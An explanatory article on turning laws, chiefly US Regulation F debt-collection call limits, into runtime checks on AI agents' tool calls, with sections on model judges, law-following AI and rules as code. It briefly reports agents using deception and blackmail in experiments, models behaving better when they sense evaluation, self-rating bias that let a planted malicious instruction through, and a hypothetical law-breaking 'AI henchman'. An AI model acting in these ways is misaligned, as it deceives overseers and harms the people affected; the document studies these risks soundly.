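# Encoding laws and regulations as runtime checks for AI agents

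## What it means to check an agent's actions against the law

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It is usually a large language model with a set of tools. The model acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software send an email, issue a refund or dial a number. Many of these actions fall under laws that legislators wrote with human staff in mind. A runtime check tests such an action while the agent is running, either before the action takes effect or as soon as it does. To base a check on a statute or regulation, someone has to turn text written for lawyers into a test that a computer can apply as the agent acts.

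Debt collection by telephone is a compact example. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes training and testing an agent for such calls in Thailand. The United States has similar duties under Regulation F, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule. A call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. at the consumer's location counts as inconvenient unless the collector knows otherwise (eCFR, *§ 1006.6 Communications in connection with debt collection*). More than seven calls to one person about one debt within seven days are presumed to be unlawful repeated calling unless evidence rebuts this (CFPB, *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct*).

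Suppose a US debt collector's agent has to reach a consumer in Chicago about a credit card debt. On Monday at 6:10 p.m. Chicago time, it requests the account record, which shows seven unanswered calls since the previous Wednesday. It then issues a second tool call, to dial the consumer's mobile number. The agent's trace is the time-ordered record of what it received, said and did. The hour is fine, but the trace and the call history show that this would be the eighth call in six days, which the dialling request alone does not show. A check on call frequency therefore has to catch the request after the agent issues it and before the telephone system acts on it. *Agent-C*, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), works this way, adding each proposed call to the trace so far and testing whether the longer trace would still satisfy the specification.

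### From legal text to verdict

Several pieces of work lie between the regulation and a blocked call, and an error in any of them can spoil the result.

| Link | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Regulation F in its current version | The firm picks the wrong law, or an old version of the right one. |
| Interpretation | The count covers calls to one person about one debt and leaves out calls that never connected | The firm's reading differs from the one a court or regulator would adopt. |
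| Code or prompt | A counter over the past seven days, or an instruction to a language model | The translation loses an exception or adds a prohibition. |
| Facts | Time and outcome of each earlier call, and the debt it concerned | A missing or false record makes a correct rule give a wrong answer. |
| Verdict | The eighth call exceeds the count | The check passes an unlawful act (a missed violation) or flags a lawful one (a false alarm). |
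| Action | The system allows, amends, blocks or escalates the call | The block comes too late, or the agent gets the same result with another tool. |
| Record | An entry with the request, the rule, the facts and the verdict | The entry omits something a reviewer needs to reconstruct the decision. |

Someone has to interpret a law before coding it, even when the law contains a number. The CFPB says in its *Debt Collection Rule FAQs* that the rule sets no "limit" or "cap" on calls. A collector who makes up to seven calls is presumed to comply, and one who makes more is presumed to violate the rule, but evidence can overturn either presumption. A programmer would naturally treat seven calls as a cap, but seven calls in one day may be harassment, and an eighth may be lawful, for instance because another law required it. The regulation doesn't settle whether the check should block every eighth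 call or send it to a person, so somebody at the firm has to decide.

Translating a rule into code can produce errors that no human reader of the rule would make. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model turned customer-service policies into rules for blocking tool calls. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two look-up tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past it.

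A sound rule can still fail if the check lacks the facts it needs. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations, some with gates meant to verify the evidence before the agent changed a database. The gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations that Im traced step by step, the evidence summary given to the gates had lost the order status and the customer's authentication, and the gates rejected valid requests.

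A check can do more than allow or block an action. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which every rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. In its example, the software pauses to ask the user before an agent transfers money to someone who is not a verified family member. Asking is a form of escalation, which means handing a decision to a person because the check cannot settle it. A rule can also stop the action, substitute a predefined one, or have a language model re-examine the situation. For the debt collector, a substitution might move the call to later in the week.

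### Code, a second model, or the agent itself

A deterministic check is ordinary code outside the agent that always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. It might count recent calls or, as in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), run short Python tests on the contents of a tool call and the state of a database. Yu and colleagues tested an agent with 26 billion parameters, small by current standards, on simulated airline customer service. With the airline's policy only in the agent's instructions, 66.3% of the tool calls that changed data broke the policy clauses under test, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of one clause about customer confirmation. A deterministic gate cut the share from 66.3% to 2.6% and took microseconds per decision. In a separate banking test, the agent completed 70.8% of legitimate tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, although with only 16 tasks the gap could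 be chance.

Code works well for a bright-line rule, which depends on plain facts such as the hour of the day. It works poorly for a standard, a legal test that requires evaluation, such as whether the natural consequence of some conduct is to harass. In a representative procedure from the Thai project, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues could put only 8 of 35 constraints into machine-checkable form. The other 27 stayed as prose in the model's instructions, with no automatic verification. The team partly compensated by limiting the agent to sentences from a catalogue that the client has approved, so it cannot make a threat over the telephone that is not in the catalogue.

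In a model-based check, a language model reads the action and the rule and decides whether the action breaks the rule. The main reason to use one is that it can take in a whole conversation and apply words like "harass" or "reasonable". It is also slower. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a verifier of this type, it added 74% to the average running time of a simulation.

A model judge can be consistent without being accurate. The one in Im's experiments gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it saw a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Human annotators had confirmed 11 cases in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, and a stronger model passed 6. When given the policy document, the stronger model caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations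 that were correct. A trivial piece of code also caught all 11, but the benchmark told it in advance whether the task called for any change, which is information a live service would not have. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system with a model-based verifier, comes with the warning that it is "a probabilistic aid" and should not be the sole control for high-stakes actions.

The remaining option is for the agent to judge its own conduct. This is one form of self-assessment, in which the agent or the firm that runs it decides whether the agent complied. It needs little extra software, and the agent already has the whole conversation in its context. But the agent is not an independent judge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated an action in a fresh conversation and how they rated it when it appeared as their own earlier turn. The models tended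 to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In one code-review setting, this made them five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a planted malicious instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the work had little effect, so asking the same model in a fresh conversation removes much of the problem.

Other measurements found a smaller bias. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a panel of four models scored agents' behaviour. Dropping the model scoring its own run changed only 6 of 318 verdicts, all from safe to misaligned. But a panel's median hides most of the effect of one lenient member, and an agent that checks itself has no panel. Models' reports about their own habits are even weaker evidence. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models chose "explicit admission" as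 their typical way of correcting a mistake in 96.4% of answers, but its average frequency in their actual tasks was 22.9%.

A separate model is a more independent judge of an agent's actions than the agent itself, but it may favor agents built on related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of four model judges showed its largest preference for customer-service agents from its own model family. A deployer that wants an impartial check would do better to use a judge from a different developer. Even then, or if the check is plain code, the deployer chooses, configures and pays for it, so to a regulator the result is still the firm's own assessment.

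A system can also combine these options. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model only to extract particular features of a situation, such as where a value in a tool call came from, and then applies fixed rules to make the decision. This makes the final step predictable, but the verdict still depends on how accurately the model extracts those features.

### Filters, permissions and company policies

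Agents usually run behind several controls, and a legal check is easy to confuse with the others. A content filter, for example, examines text. It might stop a voicemail that contains an obscenity, which Regulation F also forbids, so a filter can serve as one component of a legal check. But it would not stop the eighth call, however polite the script. Filters that look at one message at a time also miss the history on which many duties depend, such as whether a customer gave consent earlier. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) makes this point in presenting C-Trace, a monitor for European data protection law.

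An access permission determines which tools and data an agent may use. *ActGov* separates these permissions from the rules on conduct. The software first limits the agent to the tools its task requires, then checks each use of those tools against further rules. The debt collector's agent needs permission to dial to do its job, but that permission does not make every phone call lawful.

A company policy differs from a law in who made it and who can waive it. Creditors in the Thai project add steps of their own, such as a limit on repeated requests for payment, and a US collector might likewise stop at five calls a week as a margin of safety. The firm can drop its own limit at any time but cannot waive Regulation F, so a log should show which of the two led to a block. The distinction also matters when reading the research, because the airline tests by Yu and colleagues and by Im concern business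 policies, which are fairly explicit and written for one kind of service. The tests are good evidence of how reliably software enforces a written rule, but much less useful for judging whether anyone has read a statute correctly.

### Where the duty lies

Some papers propose building the law into the agent itself. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) uses "legal autonomy" to mean the lawful activity of AI agents. It can be achieved by constraining developers, deployers, users and data, or by limiting what the agent can do to its surroundings, which includes encoding existing rules in its software. The paper sketches the second approach for a self-driving car that would decide whether the California Vehicle Code allows it to start its engine. *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, by Greenwood and Stern, proposes checkpoints for agents that buy and book things.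 Before a transaction, the agent compares its plan with the applicable legal terms, then flags a conflict, changes course or asks a person.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider field of designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law. Researchers in this field draw on the content of legal rules, on lawyers' methods of interpretation, and on legal structures such as the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Runtime checks mostly draw on the content of rules. Kolt and colleagues see legal alignment as a complement to regulating the firms that build and use AI. They also note that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with duties of their own, which the "law-following AI" proposal would change.

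For now, the duty normally falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the agent. Regulation F applies to the "debt collector", regardless of what makes the calls. The underlying reason, according to Constant and colleagues, is that current AI systems cannot hold rights, so they have none that a sanction could take away. If a self-driving car injures someone, the victim sues the manufacturer, which then has to explain why the software decided as it did. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held a company liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

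A runtime check is therefore a way for the deployer to try to comply with the law, but passing it does not establish that the deployer has complied. In one example from the CFPB's official commentary, a debt collector places seven unanswered calls in seven days and sends many unsolicited emails about the debt over the same period. A check that only counts calls would pass every one, because seven is within the limit. Under the commentary, however, the calls and emails together likely amount to harassment, which the general prohibition forbids.

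The law can take efforts to comply into account. Federal debt-collection law, for example, gives collectors a defence for good-faith errors if they maintain procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. Under the eCFR text, those procedures can include confirming and documenting that an email address or mobile number belongs to the consumer. If a message about the debt reaches a stranger anyway, the disclosure is still a violation, but the procedures can affect whether the collector is liable for it.

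## Choosing which laws to check and how strictly

The deployer must first decide which legal duties to check at runtime. A firm with a customer-facing agent may have hundreds, from calling hours to staff training, and many don't relate to any single tool call. Sorting the duties before writing any checks shows what information each check will need and which duties need another kind of control.

| Kind of duty | Example | What a check needs | Usual treatment |
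|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | No debt-collection calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. at the consumer's location | The time and the consumer's location | Deterministic check |
| Duty that depends on earlier events | No more text messages to a consumer who has asked the collector not to text | A full history, including requests made by phone or letter | Deterministic check on the trace and the firm's records |
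| Duty that depends on outside facts | No payments to a person on a sanctions list | A current list and reliable identity data | Automatic look-up, with escalation for near matches |
| Evaluative standard | No conduct whose natural consequence is to harass | The whole context, and a judgement about it | Model-based check, escalation or both |
| Organisational duty | A data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing | Nothing that a single action contains | A process run by people |

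Duties often fit more than one row. The calling-hours rule sets a bright line, but the check also depends on an outside fact, the phone's location, because a mobile phone with a Chicago number may ring in Los Angeles.

Organisational duties are the easiest to overlook, because a dashboard full of passed checks can make it look as if the firm has complied with the whole law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires those who deploy high-risk systems to assign human oversight to competent people, and a firm can breach that duty even if every call its agent makes is lawful. Software can at most confirm that a document is on file. For example, it can refuse to start the agent until someone has signed the impact assessment, but it can't check whether the assessment was any good.

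### The law-following AI proposal

After sorting laws, a deployer still has to decide which matter most. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed answer. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break a broad set of laws, even if ordered to by their principal (the person or body they act for). Their main concern is future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They prioritize central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), and give much less weight to niche areas. They leave the exact list open and are unsure when the law should impose such a requirement on private firms.

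Earlier legal scholars tended to imagine programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can now read and reason about statutes with some reliability, so developers could instead build agents with a general disposition to obey the law. This constraint would sit inside the agent, whereas most runtime checks sit outside it. The agent would find the applicable rules, keep track of changes to them and consult lawyers in hard cases. The law would treat it as a "legal actor", with duties of its own but not necessarily any rights.

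They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. It would still obey most laws, since fines and lawsuits hurt its principal. Liability after the event is a weak remedy, because a violation may be hard to detect or to trace to the agent, and the firm behind it may be unable to pay damages. They therefore want agents in sensitive roles to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment.

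O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for AI agents that refuse to break the law is strongest in government. Human officials who break the law risk prosecution and sometimes personal lawsuits, but an AI agent has no fear of prison. A would-be dictator also needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and bureaucrats, who might refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who will lose eyesight without daily medicine. To punish the prisoner for disrespect, a warden forges a doctor's note that stops the doses. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. The statute doesn't apply to an AI warden because it is not a "person", so there is no liability for the state to cover. That leaves the prisoner with nobody to sue, since the medical staff were deceived and the state itself is immune in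 the example. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to refuse in the first place.

Developers could instead train agents to follow moral values, and to some extent they already do. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is a more legitimate guide in a democracy, because elected legislatures make it and independent courts review it, while a small group of company employees chooses an AI system's values. They cite the dispute over Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Law also has recognised sources and is usually more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disagreements about its meaning. It is still not a complete guide to conduct, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't say it should be the only constraint. Kolt and colleagues likewise call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other methods can build on.

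### Can anyone build it?

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal part of the proposal, since Spain already allows regulators to fine investment funds and communities of property owners that are not legal persons, and Britain's authorised unit trusts work in a similar way. Hernandez Delgado objects on technical grounds. In experiments by Anthropic, capable agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, often despite explicit prohibitions. Other work found that models can recognise when they are being evaluated and behave better during the evaluation. Hernandez Delgado concludes that training for lawfulness may produce "performative compliance", where an agent obeys the law while someone is watching.

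This objection targets the proposal's weakest point, because a minimum score before deployment is of little use if the agent behaves differently afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues largely concede this, saying that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods offer no strong guarantee that they will. Hernandez Delgado's remedies include tests to catch agents that defect in some contexts, as well as monitoring and capability limits after deployment. Runtime checks fall into this post-deployment category. A deterministic check on a payment works the same way whether or not the agent is sincere, provided the agent has no other way to access the money.

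Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest loophole. To follow the spirit, it must work out a rule's purpose, which requires moral and social judgement, so on this view the problem of choosing values returns. The argument is sound, but the problem that returns is an easier one. Judges face the same choice, and an agent that has to find the purpose of a particular statute has much more guidance than one that has to decide what is good, and a court can correct its mistakes. For external checks, the risk of loopholes matters more in practice, as the call counter that ignored the collector's emails showed.

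In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record several doubts:

- Some participants thought that ordinary liability, adapted from the rules that make employers answer for employees, could give private firms enough reason to keep their agents lawful. Others replied that insurers would absorb much of the cost, and that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity.
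- Treating the agent as a legal actor might draw attention away from its developer.
- Duties without any rights may be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require a right to counsel or appeal. The authors agree that this "seems correct".
- An agent might learn to use a protected characteristic, or a proxy for one, when it decides whom to refuse. If it associated men with violent crime, it could turn down a man's request and grant the same request from a woman.

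Few participants disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials, so the case for the proposal is strongest in the public sector. For private deployers, which are already responsible for what their agents do, the proposal is more useful as a guide to priorities than as a substitute for checks.

### Rules that nobody expected to be enforced

Legislators often write rules expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time, but automated compliance applies them every time. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop proceedings that people dislike perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. They also cite research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, that considered what would happen if comprehensive automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement online. Rules that regulators rarely enforce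 could start to have effects that legislators never intended.

The law-following AI article warns that agents that never break a rule could keep bad laws in place, because some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve. It also warns that one eccentric ruling would do far more damage than it does today if a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent interprets a statute. It suggests sending disputes over these interpretations first to a panel of randomly chosen district judges.

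This objection is weaker when a firm checks its own agent. The firm can't defend a violation by saying that regulators seldom pursue it, and a memo recording its decision to ignore a rule could be used as evidence against it. The objection is more serious if a government requires the same checks across an industry, because that removes discretion that officials and courts now exercise. Even for a single firm, the objection is a good reason to use hard blocks sparingly. A check can flag a breach of a minor rule and let the action proceed while a lawyer considers whether the firm has read the rule too strictly.

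### Setting the threshold

O'Keefe and colleagues think a law-following agent should sometimes be able to take an action that may be illegal. They don't say how likely illegality has to be before the agent must refuse, so a deployer has to choose that threshold.

The strictest policy is to block any action whose legality is in doubt. This makes sense when the possible harm is grave and permanent, but almost every action carries some legal doubt, so an agent under this policy would do very little. Blocking can also break the law, which sometimes requires an action, such as sending a notice by a deadline. In a military example from the workshop proceedings, an autonomous weapon with permissive targeting rules endangers civilians, while an overcautious one may fail to fire on a lawful target and leave allied soldiers exposed.

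The least strict kind of check lets the action through, warns someone and logs it. This takes few resources and keeps the agent useful, but it only protects anyone if a person reads the warnings and can still correct the problem.

A middle option is to block an action when the probability that it is illegal exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, let *p* be the probability of illegality, *H* the harm that remains after any repair if the action is unlawful, and *C* the harm from blocking a lawful action. The expected harm is *p* × *H* from allowing the action and (1 − *p*) × *C* from blocking it. Blocking is therefore better when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

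Suppose that wrongly blocking an action costs a debt collector and its customers 10 units, and that a human reviewer costs 6 units per case and is always right. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

| Action | Remaining harm if unlawful | Threshold without a reviewer | With a reviewer available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email debt details to an address that may belong to a stranger | 990 | 1% | Allow below 0.6%, ask from 0.6% to 40%, block above 40% |
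| Send the same details to a contractor that can delete them on request | 90 | 10% | Allow below 6.7%, ask from 6.7% to 40%, block above 40% |
| Send a notice that may have a formatting defect | 10 | 50% | Never worth asking; allow below 50%, block above |

At a 5% chance of illegality, allowing the email has an expected loss of 49.5 units, compared with 9.5 for blocking it and 6 for asking a person, so the check should escalate. In the contractor case, going ahead at the same probability has an expected loss of only 4.5, because the firm can undo most of the harm, so the check should allow the transfer and log it. Less severe harm also raises the probability needed to justify blocking, so blocking for the formatting defect makes sense only when the defect is more likely than not.

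The choice of *H* is a moral one, and *H* should measure harm to the people affected. If the firm instead enters the fine multiplied by its chance of getting caught, the formula describes exactly how an AI henchman would decide. For the most serious offences, a flat prohibition is better than any trade-off.

A limit on the risk of each action needs a matching limit on the total. If an agent sends 10,000 emails, each with a 0.5% chance of unlawfully exposing someone's debt, every email passes the check, but the firm can still expect about 50 unlawful disclosures.

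The formula also depends on the accuracy of *p*, which for a vague standard may come from a language model's own legal judgement. One way to define *p* is as the chance that a court would find the action illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this approach and sensibly add that the agent must not count its own ability to hide evidence, bribe a judge or win a presidential pardon, because these change the outcome of a case without making the conduct legal. They also point out that some rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict.

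### When laws or orders conflict

A single action can fall under several legal systems. Kolt and colleagues list places that might determine which law applies, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where the developer, deployer or user is, and where the affected people live. Location data and contract terms can help software choose between jurisdictions, and it can then look up the rules in a database. But which law applies also depends on the kind of action, and it is not settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the final say.

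Many laws that seem to conflict differ only in strictness. If one state allows seven calls a week and another allows three, an agent that makes three complies with both. Following the stricter law doesn't work when one law requires what another forbids, as when a court in one country orders a firm to hand over records that a second country's privacy law protects. No threshold resolves that case, because every option is likely to be illegal somewhere. The check should stop the agent and pass the decision to a lawyer.

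A principal's orders can conflict with the law in two ways. A manager may order something illegal, or may give a lawful order that the agent could carry out illegally. Law-following AI covers both. For example, "get this debt paid by Friday" is a lawful order, but if the agent then makes a threatening call to the debtor, a check that only screens instructions would miss it. Checks on tool calls catch more, provided that the person giving the orders can't switch them off.

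In government, it can be unclear whether an order is unlawful. The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation, but they leave the question open. This is a serious gap, because the proposal matters most when a government offers a legal theory for what it wants to do.

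### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The choices so far assume that the deployer writes its own list of laws. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose attaching the applicable law to each action through a shared legal infrastructure called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). An independent registry would record every AI system as a "legal object" tied to an identified person or company. Each object would carry "smart legal instruments", contracts or policies written both in ordinary language and in a form that software can evaluate.

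One part of such an instrument, the legal context clause, lists the jurisdictions and types of activity in which the agent works and cites the relevant statutes, regulations and court decisions. When the agent proposes an action, the other party's location, the type of data and the type of activity determine which provisions apply. A component called the legal interlock then evaluates the action. If a provision has been written as code, the interlock runs that code. Otherwise, it uses a language-based evaluator or asks a responsible person. It can allow, deny or escalate the action, or forward it to a central system that holds information the interlock lacks. The record lists each provision and the version applied.

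Recording the version of a law helps later reviewers because laws change, sometimes retroactively. A reviewer needs to know both the date on which a provision applied to the action and the version in force when the software evaluated the action. Australia and the United States make this fairly easy by offering interfaces that return legislation or federal regulations as they stood on a given date. Singapore publishes no such interface. Even a good official register can lag behind an amendment that has already taken effect.

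With AULA, drafters still have to choose which laws to include in the clause, and any law they leave out goes unchecked. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poor drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents". They list other limits. Agents outside the registry can ignore the system, although registered parties can refuse to deal with them. When two companies' agents interact, the software usually finds a mismatch between their verdicts only after the action. If the companies are in different countries, it is unresolved whose system should decide disputed events, which brings back the problem of choosing a jurisdiction.

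There is no evidence yet that the architecture reduces unlawful conduct. The authors say it prevents certain failures "by construction", but they describe this as a design claim that still needs a formal specification, and no results are available yet from a simulation comparing it with existing controls. Their argument that economies need this kind of infrastructure deserves some caution because most of them work for Nooriam, which has applied for patents on the architecture, and three also work for LexChip, which has applied for a related hardware patent. A deployer can adopt the most useful part without a registry by storing with each check the provision it implements, the jurisdiction and the dates between which that version of the provision applies.

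## Writing legal rules as code by hand

Once a deployer has chosen a provision and recorded its version, someone has to write it as code. Rules as code is the practice of writing laws or regulations in a form a computer can execute, and governments used it long before AI agents existed. For example, the Dutch tax administration uses rule-based systems to process more than 50 million decisions a year, as Lindqvist reports in *Rules as Code in practice* (2026).

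A coder starts by splitting the text into conditions, exceptions, definitions and cross-references. In Regulation F, the sentence containing the number seven is only a small part of the rule on telephone calls. The official commentary defines a ringless voicemail, but not a text message, as a call. The count excludes calls that never connect and calls to the people listed in "§ 1006.6(d)(1)(ii) through (vi)". The coder has to turn to that separate section to learn that these are the consumer's attorney, credit reporting agencies, the creditor, and the attorneys of the creditor and the collector.

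Legal drafters usually state a general rule and then list exceptions to it, sometimes many pages later. In an ordinary programming language, a coder tends to combine the rule and all its exceptions into one long condition, which is hard to compare with the statute and must be rewritten whenever an amendment adds an exception. Languages designed for law let the coder write the general rule and each exception separately, in the same order as the statute, so a lawyer can check the code one paragraph at a time. James Grimmelmann's *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one of these languages, M++, which follows the French tax code "section by section, clause by clause".

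### Languages for "general rule unless exception"

The best-known early example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), in which Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote a large part of the 1981 Act in Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and it answers a question by working backwards. To establish that someone is a British citizen by birth, it tries to prove that the person was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, and that a parent was then a citizen or settled there. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as meeting these conditions "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog is well suited to this rule because it can treat a statement as false when it fails to prove it.

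The same convention needs care in a runtime check. If a debt collector's records show no consent from the consumer, the safe choice is to assume there was none. But if they show no conversation last week, assuming there was none lets the agent call, even though a human colleague may have spoken to the consumer and forgotten to log it.

The nationality program was a research demonstration. Logic programming is still used in tools such as Blawx, which hides the logic behind a graphical interface so that people without programming experience can write rules.

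OpenFisca, an open-source platform that began in France in 2011, calculates taxes and benefits. Its users write formulas in Python and keep rates and thresholds in separate dated files, so the same program can calculate a benefit under this year's law or the law of five years ago. French public services use it in benefit calculators, and a tool at the National Assembly uses it to estimate the effects of proposed tax changes.

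Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, comes closest to the way lawyers write. The coder copies an article of the statute into the file and writes the matching code directly below it, as a default rule or as an exception to one. If two exceptions apply and the law sets no priority between them, the program stops with an error instead of applying one without warning. The French tax administration has been rewriting its income tax calculation in Catala. In Discover Magazine's *Programming language converts laws into provably correct computer code*, two of Catala's creators, Denis Merigoux and Nicolas Chataing, defend the approach by arguing that some tax law leaves little room for interpretation and amounts to an algorithm.

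L4, a commercial language from the company Legalese, is the one aimed most directly at AI agents. A sample rule in Gorissen's *From Vibes to Verification* makes a person eligible for benefits if the person is a citizen, has resided for at least five years and has not been disqualified. The software returns yes or no, with a list of the conditions that were and weren't met. Agents can find such rules on a server and run them as tools. Gorissen co-founded Legalese, and the article names no organisation that relies on L4 in daily operation. An agent that runs a rule as a tool still decides when to run it and which facts to enter, so to stop unlawful calls, a deployer would have to place the rule between the agent and the telephone system.

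### Regulation F as a program

The call rules in Regulation F are a good test for a coder because they contain numbers, exceptions and official examples. They were in force on 16 July 2026, the date of the current eCFR text of *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020). The law firm Venable's summary of the CFPB's plans, *CFPB Agenda Shows Where Existing Rules May Change* (2026), lists no change to them among the key rulemakings.

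Besides the permitted hours and the seven-call presumption, the program needs a rule about waiting. To keep the presumption of compliance, a collector must also hold off for seven days after a telephone conversation about the debt, counting the date of the conversation as the first day. A simplified program might look like this:

```
check_call(person, debt, now):

    # Hours: § 1006.6(b)(1)(i)
    for each place where the person may be:
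        t = local time in that place
        if t < 08:00 or t > 21:00:
            return "inconvenient hour"

    # Consent: § 1006.14(b)(3)(i)
    if valid consent covers a call today:
        return "outside the frequency rules"

    # Wait: § 1006.14(b)(2)(i)(B)
    if a conversation about this debt took place
       today or on any of the previous 6 days:
        return "presumed violation: too soon"

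    # Count: § 1006.14(b)(2)(i)(A)
    n = counted calls to this person about this debt
        today and on the previous 6 days
    if n + 1 > 7:
        return "presumed violation: too many"

    return "presumed compliance on frequency"
```

The "or" in the test of hours is an interpretation. The regulation describes "a time before 8:00 a.m. and after 9:00 p.m." as inconvenient, and a coder who copied the "and" would write a test that no hour could meet.

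Suppose the agent is calling a consumer in Chicago about one credit card debt. The table shows the program's results for the agent's calls in June 2026.

| Proposed call, Chicago time | Outcome | Count, including this call | Verdict | How another coder could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 June, 6:00 p.m. | No answer | 1 | Pass | |
| Tue 2 June, 10:00 a.m. | Busy signal | 2, then back to 1 | Pass | Keeps the busy signal in the count |
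| Tue 2 June, 10:20 a.m. | Voicemail | 2 | Pass | Leaves voicemails out |
| Wed 3 to Sun 7 June, noon each day | No answer | 3 to 7 | Pass | |
| Mon 8 June, 9:00 a.m. | No answer | 7 | Pass | Counts back 168 hours and finds 8 |
| Tue 9 June, 9:00 p.m. | Consumer discusses the debt and says "call back on Friday" | 7 | Pass | Ends the permitted hours just before 9:00 |
| Fri 12 June, 10:00 a.m. | No answer | Not counted | Pass | Ignores the consent and blocks the call |
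| Mon 15 June, 10:00 a.m. | Not placed | Not reached | Too soon | Treats the consent as good for seven days and passes the call |
| Tue 16 June, 10:00 a.m. | No answer | 1 | Pass | Starts the wait on the day after the conversation and blocks the call |

On Monday 8 June, the result depends on what "seven consecutive days" means. A programmer might subtract 168 hours from the current time, which brings the previous Monday's evening call into the count. The CFPB commentary points to calendar days. In its example, a collector makes seven calls from Wednesday 1 April to Tuesday 7 April and can call again at any hour on Wednesday 8 April. The 168-hour version stops every call that the calendar version would stop for exceeding seven, so its only mistakes are false alarms. A counter that resets every Monday would be worse, because it would allow seven calls on Sunday and another seven the next day.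 The frequency rule also doesn't specify whose time zone determines when a day starts, which matters when a collector in New York calls Hawaii.

The regulation and its commentary differ slightly on a call at exactly 9:00 p.m. The regulation makes times "after 9:00 p.m." inconvenient, so the call is acceptable. The commentary's examples describe the convenient hours as "before 9:00 p.m.", which excludes it. A sensible coder would stop at 8:59 and record that the firm chose the stricter reading. The same examples show why the program loops over places. If a consumer has a mobile number from the Eastern time zone and a home address in the Pacific zone, and the collector knows nothing more, the safe hours run from 11 a.m. to 9 p.m. Eastern time.

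Code that checks for consent needs more than the date it was given. Consent can exclude calls from the count for up to seven days, but it ends sooner if the consumer withdraws it, agreed to a shorter period or has another conversation about the debt. If the database records only "consent: yes, 9 June", the check would pass the call on Monday 15 June, even though the consumer had agreed to calls only until Friday 12 June.

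The count can also change after a call is made. The program has to record a new call as connected, then correct the record if the line is busy. If the collector learns that a number belongs to someone else, calls to that number no longer count towards the consumer's total. According to insideARM's *CFPB releases Reg F guidance*, calls from the consumer don't count towards the seven-call limit, but a conversation during one still starts the waiting period.

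Even people in the industry disagree about what to count. *Regulation F*, a guide for collectors in 2026, tells a firm with three accounts for one consumer to add up the calls across all three. The CFPB commentary counts each debt separately, except for student loans serviced under a single account number. In one of its examples, a collector with three debts places 21 unanswered calls in a week, assigns seven to each debt, and keeps the presumption of compliance. A firm that follows the guide will be stricter than the commentary requires, and it should label the extra strictness as company policy in its log.

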